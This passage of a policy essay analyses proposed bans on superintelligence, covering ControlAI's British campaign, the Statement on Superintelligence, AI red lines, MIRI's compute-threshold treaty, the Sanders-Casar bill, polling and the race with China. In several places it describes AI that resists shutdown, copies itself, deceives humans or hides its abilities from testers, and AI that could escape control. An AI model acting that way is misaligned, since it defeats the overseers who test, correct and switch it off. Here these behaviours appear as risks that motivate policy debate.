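Backlash is a related danger. Bet On It's *Why Politicians Should Stay Inside the Overton Window*, written by a supporter of nearly open borders, argues that a politician who pushed for open borders now would probably cause policy to swing between extremes. Public opinion, it argues, has to change first, because the "Overton window" is the range of policies the public currently finds acceptable. San Francisco's loosened ban on facial recognition partly fits this pattern. The argument is mainly about people in office, however, and if they must wait for opinion to change, somebody outside government has to change it.

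Advocates of regulation will most naturally object that a ban campaign delays regulation, and this delay can make F negative. Suppose a failed campaign leaves behind public awareness worth 2 points but cuts another group's chance of winning regulation from 40 percent to 30 percent. If that regulation is worth 30 points, the lower chance reduces expected value by 3 points, so F is 2 − 3 = −1. The ban in the example above would then score 9.1, well behind regulation.

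A demand for a ban does not always delay milder rules. In May 1996, while campaigners were demanding a total ban on landmines, governments tightened the existing restrictions. Had the campaign failed, roughly those restrictions would have remained. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a US bill to ban superintelligence (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). By early December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious proposals in Congress to regulate the most capable models. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The ban bill clearly did not stop these proposals, but their timing is poor evidence that the bill helped them. AI companies had also been disclosing alarming behaviour by their own models, which gave legislators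 a separate reason to act.

Winning a ban can also set campaigners back. If legislators pass one so narrow that no company has to change its plans, they may feel they have dealt with the problem and refuse to return to it for years. In the formula, this is a high p with a tiny V. Campaigners can guard against it by deciding early which parts of a ban they won't give up. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez, who briefs British legislators for the campaign group ControlAI, compares this to seeking a building permit, where the builder should protect the walls that hold up the house but give way on a windowsill rather than lose the permit.

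Weak regulation can also end debate on an issue, so that risk is hardly a reason to ask for less. Advocates who want a ban but ask only for reporting rules may later struggle to explain why the rules they won aren't enough.

### ControlAI in the British Parliament

The non-profit ControlAI wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Its plan is to first make legislators and the public aware of the danger, then build a coalition of countries, and only then obtain national bans and an international agreement (ControlAI, 2026).

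Its staff had no contacts in Parliament when they began briefing British parliamentarians in late 2024. They wrote to members, explained the risk of human extinction to those who agreed to meet, and asked them to sign a public statement. Signatories affirm that leading scientists and AI executives want the world to make extinction risk a priority, and that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". They also call on Britain to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but the statement does not mention a ban.

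By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had persuaded 125 legislators to sign a text containing the word "extinction", although parliamentary staff and some members had warned that nobody would. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. García Martínez writes that the first supporters were the hardest to get, and that numbers then grew steadily with each round of briefings. After 40 or 50 had signed, members began introducing their colleagues and the work became easier.

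An assessment co-written by lgonza on the Effective Altruism Forum compares ControlAI's campaign with eight others and calls it one of the fastest and most efficient advocacy campaigns in recent British politics. About three staff members did the parliamentary work, and nearly half of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. The assessment discloses that its writers belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that they let ControlAI comment on a draft.

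The campaigns rank differently when only members of the House of Commons (MPs) are counted than when every kind of parliamentarian is. On the broader count, ControlAI gained about eight supporters a month, twice the rate of Zero Hour, a climate campaign that the assessment treats as its closest match. But Zero Hour's total includes no devolved legislators, and two other campaigns counted only MPs.

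| Campaign | Request | MPs | Months | MPs a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Sign a statement on AI risk | About 46 | 16 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour | Back a climate and nature bill | 192 | 66 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | Back a referendum on the European Union | 87 | 12 | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask | Sign a motion for a climate law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |

On this measure ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. Its pace was still respectable, because the other campaigns concerned subjects MPs had argued about for years. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. The Big Ask also had a far larger staff than ControlAI.

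The signatures show that dozens of politicians from rival parties will put their names to a claim that their own staff thought too strange to sign. They are little evidence of what Parliament as a whole thinks, since members who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email. About 46 MPs is 7 percent of the House of Commons. A campaign can also lose supporters at an election. The Conservative Environment Network once had more than 130 MPs and lost many of them in 2024.

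Most of the signatories also have no power to set policy. lgonza counts at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The assessment acknowledges that the two sides were targeting different people, but in Britain ministers control most of the time for passing laws. The assessment recommends ControlAI to donors as highly cost-effective. Its evidence shows that ControlAI recruits supporters cheaply, but doesn't establish whether they will change the law.

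ControlAI has since asked for more, drafting a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. Bills from individual members very rarely become law, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. The government refused, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Later that month ControlAI's Andrea Miotti made the same demand to a wider audience in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026).

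The letter allows a rough comparison of support for the two demands. In May, 93 members at Westminster had signed a call for regulation, and in September more than 70 signed a call for a ban. The lists may contain different people, and ControlAI had spent far longer collecting the earlier one. Even so, the campaign does not seem to have lost most of its support by moving from regulation to a ban. Asking for regulation first probably helped, since members had already accepted that superintelligence was a security threat before anyone asked them to prohibit it. The campaign against killer robots moved the other way, from a ban toward a duty of human control.

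In late 2026 Burnham warned that AI could soon operate without human control and called for urgent international agreement (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). A failed demand for a ban might lead to this kind of milder commitment. But the prime minister might have given the same warning without ControlAI's campaign, after watching the technology advance. García Martínez, who has good reason to credit the campaign, also attributes Parliament's growing interest to sexual deepfakes and the speed of AI development.

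## What proposed bans on frontier AI would prohibit

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence may want to forbid a finished system with superhuman abilities, or the computing or research that could produce it. The main proposals since September 2025 differ in what they forbid, whom they bind, how long the ban would last and how anyone would recognize a breach.

### Banning superintelligence by name

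In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Governments could lift it only once scientists broadly agreed that the work would proceed "safely and controllably" and there was "strong public buy-in".

Tens of thousands of people signed the text, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work led to modern AI, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, both signed.

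Because the prohibition would end when its conditions are met, it is a moratorium rather than a permanent ban. The Statement names nobody to decide whether the conditions have been met, and reasonable people could disagree. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task, so there was clearly no consensus that superintelligence would be safe. But if that 38 percent fell to 5 percent, some people would call it a consensus and others would point to the remaining 5 percent. Public buy-in could mean a referendum, a series of opinion polls or a vote in a legislature, in one country or in all of them.

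This vagueness probably helped the Statement attract such different signatories, since Rice and Bannon would have trouble agreeing on which institution should lift the ban. Vague wording does little harm in a petition, but a court couldn't apply it. The word "development" is a particular problem, because a company may not know whether the model it is training will turn out to be superintelligent. Under the Statement's wording, the clearest evidence of a breach would come only after the company had built the prohibited system.

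### Red lines for uses and behaviour

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced at the United Nations in September 2025, has a narrower aim. More than 200 prominent people urged governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement, on what nobody may do with AI and what AI systems must never do.

The signatories left the list of red lines to governments, but the organizers suggested examples. Some would ban uses of AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons, using it to watch whole populations, or letting a chatbot pass itself off as a human. Others would ban building AI that copies or significantly improves itself without human permission, or that its operators can't shut down.

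A company could keep training more capable models under these rules, as long as none of the models crossed a red line. This makes the red lines much easier to accept than a ban on superintelligence, but less useful to someone who thinks a superintelligent system would be dangerous however well it had behaved in tests.

Some of these breaches are easier to detect than others. An inspector can chat with an online service to check whether it discloses that it is a machine, but nobody outside a nuclear-armed state can easily find out how much of its launch system relies on AI.

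With less than a month of 2026 left, governments had not reached the agreement. Some of the suggested lines already exist in regional law. The EU, for example, prohibits certain kinds of social scoring. The suggested line on autonomous weapons is covered by the CCW's talks, which are unfinished.

### Limits on computing and research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, tried to write a ban that inspectors could apply before anyone built a dangerous system. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, limits training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. States would prohibit new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

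The treaty would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40 percent of full speed, they would perform 6.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. They would reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations in 18 days but would need almost five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. An owner who obeyed the chip limit could therefore secretly exceed the lower threshold, but would be unlikely to exceed the upper one soon enough to matter. A data centre with 10,000 of the same chips would pass the upper threshold in less than three days.

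MIRI set the thresholds low because nobody knows how much computing it would take to produce a dangerous model, and the group thinks that setting them too high would be far worse than setting them too low. States could change the thresholds later.

A limit on computing doesn't stop researchers from finding ways to get more ability out of each operation, so the treaty would also prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers as well as monitoring. The research ban is the hardest part of the treaty to write clearly, because a method that trains models with half the computing would help somebody build superintelligence and would also make translation software cheaper.

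The United States and China would lead the agreement and be the first members of its executive council. Each state would apply the rules to companies and people on its territory. The coalition would use sanctions, visa bans and controls on chip exports to pressure states that stayed out, and would disrupt superintelligence projects "if needed". The prohibition would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, possibly for decades. Meanwhile, people could keep using existing AI.

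MIRI accepts that under its proposed treaty the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead and inspections might expose secrets. It considers superintelligence an exception to its view that "bans are not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies". It admits that the political will for the treaty does not exist yet and proposes a series of smaller steps toward it.

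### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, would permanently prohibit superintelligence, temporarily pause work on advanced models and direct the United States to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a 3 September 2026 announcement from Sanders' office.

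Sanders and Casar seem to have changed their definition of superintelligence in September. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would arguably have included chatbots already on sale, since they match most people at translation, programming and many exams. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill introduced on 23 September as covering systems that beat humans in most domains or tasks. The bill also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

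A law banning superintelligence needs to define it because the word has no settled meaning. On 29 September President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The government's new term therefore includes ordinary uses of AI, such as spam filters. The order changes the term federal agencies use but not existing legal definitions, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*

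The bill's broadest prohibition covers what it calls superintelligence precursor characteristics, traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one of them. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another involves getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports three more, which are a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

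The pause has a much simpler test and would apply at once to systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, ten times the draft treaty's upper threshold. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had written clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it.

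Violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, so an executive who ignored signs that a model had a forbidden trait might be liable even without intending to build such a model.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues the list of traits would outlaw AI that companies already use. It quotes the sponsors' press release, in which they say today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. But if the sponsors describe today's models accurately, the leading companies would be breaking the law by possessing them, and few advanced systems would be left for the new department to charter.

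The magazine opposes most regulation, but its objection is sound given the wording it quotes. Sanders and Casar could answer that models which can hack and automate research are already too dangerous to keep. That position is defensible, but it would mean withdrawing existing products as well as stopping the next generation. They could also define the traits more narrowly by setting a threshold for each, such as the ability to do a month of an expert's research without help.

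Some people who worry about AI also think the bill goes too far. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and accepts that a pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary. He objects that the ban would be permanent and that the United States would adopt it alone. He was responding to the 3 September announcement, but the permanent ban stayed in the bill.

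Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It had made no visible progress by early December and will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Casar told an interviewer in November that he wants the next Congress to consider a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. He thought some Republicans might support it.

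A shorter bill would still need to define "recursive self-improvement" carefully. Reason notes that the term appears once in the existing bill, without a definition. Programmers at AI companies already use AI to write code and run experiments, so legislators would have to decide how much of the work a human must do.

### What each proposal bans

Sanders had introduced a bill with a more tangible target in March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026) would stop construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. Construction of a warehouse-sized building is easy to see. But existing data centres could keep training models, and a new one may be used only for something harmless, such as storing photographs.

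The table sorts the proposals by the object of the ban.

| Object of the ban | Proposal | When the ban would end | How others would recognize a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A use | Red lines on nuclear launch, mass surveillance and impersonation | No end date suggested | By catching someone doing it |
| A capability | Statement on Superintelligence | When scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it | The Statement does not say |
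| A capability | Sanders-Casar ban on superintelligence and systems with precursor traits | Ban on superintelligence is permanent | By testing a system |
| A quantity of compute | Draft treaty, above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | When superintelligence can be built safely | By tracking chips and checking their use |
| A quantity of compute | Sanders-Casar pause, from 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | When the new department is ready | From records of the training run |
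| A line of research | Draft treaty | When superintelligence can be built safely | Through interviews and whistleblowers |
| A building | Sanders's March 2026 bill | When Congress passes a law on AI's dangers | By looking for construction |

### Capability or compute

A capability definition describes what people are afraid of. If a system could overpower humanity, it would not matter whether its developer had used 10<sup>23</sup> or 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train it. The definition also doesn't go out of date when engineers find methods that need less computation, and it doesn't cover large but harmless models.

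Testers can't find that a model beats humans in most domains until its developer has built it, and by then someone may have copied it. They would also have to decide whether "human" means an average adult or the best expert in each field, and how to count domains. No one could safely run a full test of whether a system can disempower humanity, so regulators would have to test for simpler abilities that might together let it do so.

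The precursor traits in the Sanders-Casar bill are a reasonable attempt to do that, but they show why it is difficult. Testers know how to measure hacking and deception because current models can already do both to some degree. So a trait that appears early enough to serve as a warning is likely to appear in products people already use. A model that can deceive humans may also be able to hide its other abilities from testers.

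A compute threshold avoids most of this. A developer can calculate the number of operations in advance by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the planned running time, and inspectors can check the calculation afterwards. The threshold is close to a bright line, but it measures an input rather than how dangerous the model is. A model that only forecasts the weather would count the same as one that writes computer viruses if both used the same amount of compute.

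### Two models against the thresholds

Two models that MIRI uses as examples show both kinds of error. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Both companies released their models in 2025 for anyone to download.

The two models are four and five times the draft treaty's upper threshold, so the treaty would ban training new models of that size, although neither is anywhere near superintelligence. It would let people keep using existing copies. Both models are below the threshold for the Sanders-Casar pause, at 40 and 50 percent of it. The bill's precursor rule might still forbid them, depending on how much ability to deceive or hack makes a model a precursor. Because the bill applies to possession, that could affect anyone in the United States with a copy.

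Critics object that MIRI's threshold catches harmless models, and MIRI answers that the danger comes from later models trained with the same amount of computing. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. A developer could then match gpt-oss-120B with 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations after one year. After two years it would need 5.6 × 10<sup>23</sup>, which the treaty would allow with approval. After six years it would need about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> and would not have to tell anyone.

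At the same rate, much stronger models would eventually fall below the upper threshold. A model that needs 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations now, a hundred times as many as gpt-oss-120B, would need about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> after six years. The rate is only an assumption, but at any similar rate a fixed threshold could not delay superintelligence for decades. States would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would cover more and more harmless models, or enforce the ban on research well enough to slow the improvement.

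DeepSeek-R1 also shows why a threshold needs a rule for which operations count. DeepSeek made R1 by further training an earlier model, V3, whose own training accounts for most of the 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If the law counted each stage separately, a developer could stay under the limit by splitting training into several runs. But if it counted every operation in a model's history, a small company that made a minor change to a large downloaded model could break the law with a few days of computing.

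Legislators can combine the two approaches by using compute to decide which models to examine and capability tests to decide which to forbid. The Sanders-Casar bill could work roughly this way once its department existed, because companies would have to submit plans before building advanced systems and get approval before releasing them. The department could stop a large training run in time, but it would miss a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations unless someone tested it anyway.

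## Whether frontier AI has the features that helped earlier bans

Legislators will adopt a ban on superintelligence, however well drafted, only if enough of them think that the technology is too dangerous to allow and that their country can do without it. Earlier campaigns persuaded legislators most easily when the harm was obvious, the technology was dispensable and the states that mattered were willing to join.

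### Whether the danger is inherent

Supporters of a ban argue that superintelligence would be dangerous no matter who built it. If nobody knows how to get a system smarter than humans to do what humans want, a careful company faces much the same danger as a careless one.

The argument that a superintelligence could escape control concerns a malfunction, so it differs from the argument that worked against blinding lasers, which injure people when they work as intended. Human cloning is a closer comparison, because some opponents object to it only while it endangers mother and child. The Statement on Superintelligence would similarly let governments lift the prohibition once scientists agreed the work was safe. But campaigners who rely on this argument will no longer be able to use it if engineers solve the control problem.

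Other objections would remain even if superintelligence could be controlled. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that the reasons against advanced AI that Americans rated highest concerned human extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power. The concentration of power is an inherent harm in the strict sense, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence would make it worse by allowing whoever owned it to dominate everyone else.

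The best-known reply comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the chance depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

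Amodei is surely right that design matters. But if one uncontrolled superintelligence is enough for a catastrophe, every developer able to build one has to design its systems well, and he accepts that there are a sizable number of such developers. His argument therefore supports binding rules for all developers, even if it doesn't support a ban.

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 percent of American adults were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Harm that depends on the user is usually an argument for restricting a technology rather than banning it, so campaigners for a ban have to persuade many people who already worry about AI, but mainly about its misuse.

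### What a ban would give up

Frontier AI is far more useful than anything earlier campaigners managed to ban. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly program four years ago and now produce most of the leading AI companies' code. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and boasts of a potential market of $30 trillion. That is roughly the yearly output of the United States.

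These forecasts come from people with something to sell. But governments had only forecasts when they voted on bombing from the air, and they still based their votes on those forecasts.

The expected military gains are just as large. Hatz finds that scholars and political actors increasingly see AI as a source of strategic advantage that could upset the balance of power. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Roll Call reported.

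Supporters of a ban reply that a system nobody can control has no use, even to a military, which would gain nothing from a weapon that decides for itself which war to fight. Many voters share the premise that people would not be able to control such a system. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports a survey in which 61 percent expected humans to keep little or no control over superintelligent AI.

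The reply is convincing for an uncontrollable superintelligence but less so for the models that come before it. Each of those models is likely to be worth more than the last, and no developer knows in advance which one will be too capable to control. A company can therefore fully accept the argument and still want to build the next model.

Ban proposals partly deal with this by leaving most existing AI legal. If today's models, or specialized ones, could deliver most of the hoped-for medicines, superintelligence would be more dispensable than its promoters claim. Nobody knows how much of the benefit these models could provide.

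Some opponents think doing without AI would be disastrous. In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander put the chance of extinction or severe decline within a century at 50 percent or more without AI, and the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20 percent. Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, replied that none of the dangers Alexander listed came close to 50 percent. Heninger cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 1 in 30 for an existential catastrophe from biological threats this century. Even Alexander favoured short, carefully designed pauses.

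### Evidence and investment arrive together

Campaigners against AI no longer have to rely on science fiction to make their case. In a Quinnipiac poll taken after warnings about rogue AI agents, 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that even leaders of frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

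Official attitudes in Washington have also changed. Shortly before the Statement on Superintelligence appeared in October 2025, the White House science adviser dismissed the "existential risk" of AI and its AI adviser accused an Anthropic executive of fear-mongering, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. A year later, Trump held a summit with the heads of leading AI companies. Amodei reports that a White House accord now advocates steps similar to his proposal to put outside evaluators inside the companies. Congress has still not passed a federal law on AI.

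More people are gaining a financial stake in frontier AI. Karpf notes that Anthropic has made a profit for two quarters in a row. Once it sells shares to the public, a ban would cost savers and pension funds money as well as the founders. As with aerial bombing in 1907, the technology is now close enough that governments both fear it and are tempted by it.

A shock can briefly change what governments will consider. Hatz's review describes the years from 1944 to 1951, when the atomic bomb led great powers to discuss handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The Cold War ended those discussions. An AI disaster might create a similar opening, which is a reason to draft treaties before governments want them. But nobody should count on such a disaster being small enough for the world to recover.

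### How the polls change with the question

American polls find broad unease about AI. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans hold that view. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) tested a ban directly against other policies.

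| Poll | Sample | What people supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | No superhuman AI until proven safe and controllable, or never | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | A ban on systems more powerful than today's, over mandatory safety standards | 21% (66% chose standards) |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Same voters | A temporary ban, over no regulation | 63% (17% chose no regulation) |
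| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Same voters | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show it can be controlled | 82% |
| Labow, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | The view that AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Stopping work on powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% (47% preferred slowing down) |
| Mousicos, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Opposition to companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% |

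The AI Policy Institute's results are the most revealing, because 82 percent of voters supported one kind of prohibition and only 21 percent of the same voters supported another. Part of the gap comes from the question format, since people tend to agree with a reasonable statement when they aren't offered an alternative. The ban they rejected was also broader, covering every system more powerful than today's.

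Another advantage of the standards option was its promise of measures against extreme risks, including AI that evades human control. Voters who chose it appeared to get safety without giving anything up. The poll does not test the main claim of ban supporters, which is that standards could not keep a superintelligence under control.

A campaign would therefore probably do better to ask for "no superintelligence until it is shown to be safe" than for "a ban", even where the two have the same legal effect. The Statement on Superintelligence already takes roughly this approach.

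AI also isn't yet a partisan issue the way climate change is. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Labow found that 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

But people can tell a pollster they support a ban without letting it affect their vote. A ban becomes likely only if politicians expect to lose votes by opposing it. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that Bernie Sanders was still urging candidates to "start talking about it now" when he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

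### Washington, Beijing and London

None of the three governments supports a ban on superintelligence. Trump told the UN that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that the United States would keep its lead over China. In September 2026 the British government refused to back a bill against superintelligence, although Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since called for urgent international agreement to keep AI under human control.

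China's president, Xi Jinping, made a state visit to Washington in the same week as Trump's speech. Sanders urged the two leaders to agree on limits, including a ban. The White House instead announced a step toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomes that step. A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it doesn't require either country to build less.

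The lack of American and Chinese support is a much bigger problem for a ban on superintelligence than it was for the landmine ban. Each country that destroyed its mines made its own land safer, whatever Russia did. If a superintelligence built in either the United States or China could threaten the whole world, a treaty among 120 countries that weren't building one would not protect anyone.

A smaller coalition might still have some power. The Netherlands and Taiwan, where the chipmaking companies ASML and TSMC are based, could restrict supplies to countries that refused a ban. But they would have to defy the United States, and Taiwan depends on American protection.

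### What the main camps want

Supporters of a prohibition until safety is shown start from the companies' own admissions. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make more advanced products. Casar objected to voluntary commitments that depend on each company's tolerance for risk, and said no other industry works that way.

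Amodei wants to pace AI, slowing the improvement of models so that safety work can keep up. He wrote in November 2026 that stopping or pausing development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

His proposed legislation would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators working inside companies. It would also control the overall pace and set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

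Karpf objects to letting the industry set its own pace. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and that a slower race may suit the leader. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's first essay, which makes a joint slowdown more plausible but also means that the companies asking for rules would be well placed to write them. Karpf's objection is a good argument for giving the decision to a public regulator, and Amodei wants legislation too, but it has little bearing on how fast AI should advance.

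Others would test or license models without banning any category of AI in advance. The three serious bills that Hashim and colleagues counted in Congress would let a regulator block models it found dangerous. Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". A Quinnipiac poll found 86 percent support for requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

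Testing without a ban works if regulators can recognize a dangerous model in time and are willing to block it. Supporters of a ban doubt both conditions, because a model may hide its abilities and a company that has spent billions on it will fight any decision to block it.

The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reject much of this debate. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI to electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organizations will change more slowly than the technology, which will limit how fast it has effects.

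Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. But they complain that some of the industry's harshest critics share its belief in an all-powerful superintelligence, and so concentrate on slowing AI instead of preparing society for it. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available and want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient. This is good advice whether or not a ban passes, since no ban will remove the models people have already downloaded. It would be an inadequate substitute for a ban if superintelligence could overpower those institutions, which Kapoor and colleagues consider less likely than supporters of a ban do.

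Trump's position is that the United States should win. He has resisted a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage.

### The objection that a ban hands the lead to China

Trump and Amodei disagree about speed, but both object that if the United States stopped alone, a rival would build the technology instead. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 American adults, 36 percent said China was more advanced and 12 percent said the United States was. Still, only 43 percent thought it extremely or very important for their country to lead.

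How strong the objection is depends on two probabilities. Let r be the chance that a rival builds superintelligence after the United States stops, and q the chance that whoever builds it loses control. Let C be the cost of losing control and D the cost of a rival having a superintelligence that obeys it. Suppose that without a ban the United States would certainly build one first. Leaving aside the benefits of the technology, a one-sided ban is then better than racing if

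(1 − r)qC > r(1 − q)D.

The left side is the expected disaster the ban prevents. The right side is the expected cost of a rival's success.

Suppose r is 50 percent. If q is 20 percent, the ban is better only if losing control would be more than four times as bad as a rival's victory, whereas at 80 percent it is better unless a rival's victory would be more than four times as bad as losing control. The race objection therefore cannot settle the argument by itself, because its strength depends on how dangerous superintelligence is, which the two sides already dispute. But if r is 100 percent, the left side is zero and the ban prevents nothing.

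Heninger gives reasons to think r is lower than people assume. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and when regulation destroys such a cluster, the innovation usually doesn't just move abroad. After American rules made new nuclear plants uneconomical, countries that kept building them went on using reactor types developed before 1970. During the pandemic, Russia and China approved vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective. Copying a technology is also easier than inventing it, so a rival would lose an example to copy if the leader stopped.

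These precedents only partly fit AI. China already has companies that train highly capable models, so nobody would need to move an industry there. Heninger concedes that researchers can work on AI remotely, that finished systems are software and so are easy to move, and that powerful AI would probably be very profitable for whoever adopted it. An American ban would probably slow Chinese developers but is very unlikely to stop them.

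Winning the race may also improve safety less than supporters of racing expect. Ord, in work that Hatz reviews, points out that Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project. He argues that rivals would stay close behind a leading AI project, leaving it little time to work on controlling what it had built. Others in the review propose that states deter each other from trying to dominate by threatening to sabotage the computers involved. If a rival would attack before the United States finished, racing could itself start a conflict.

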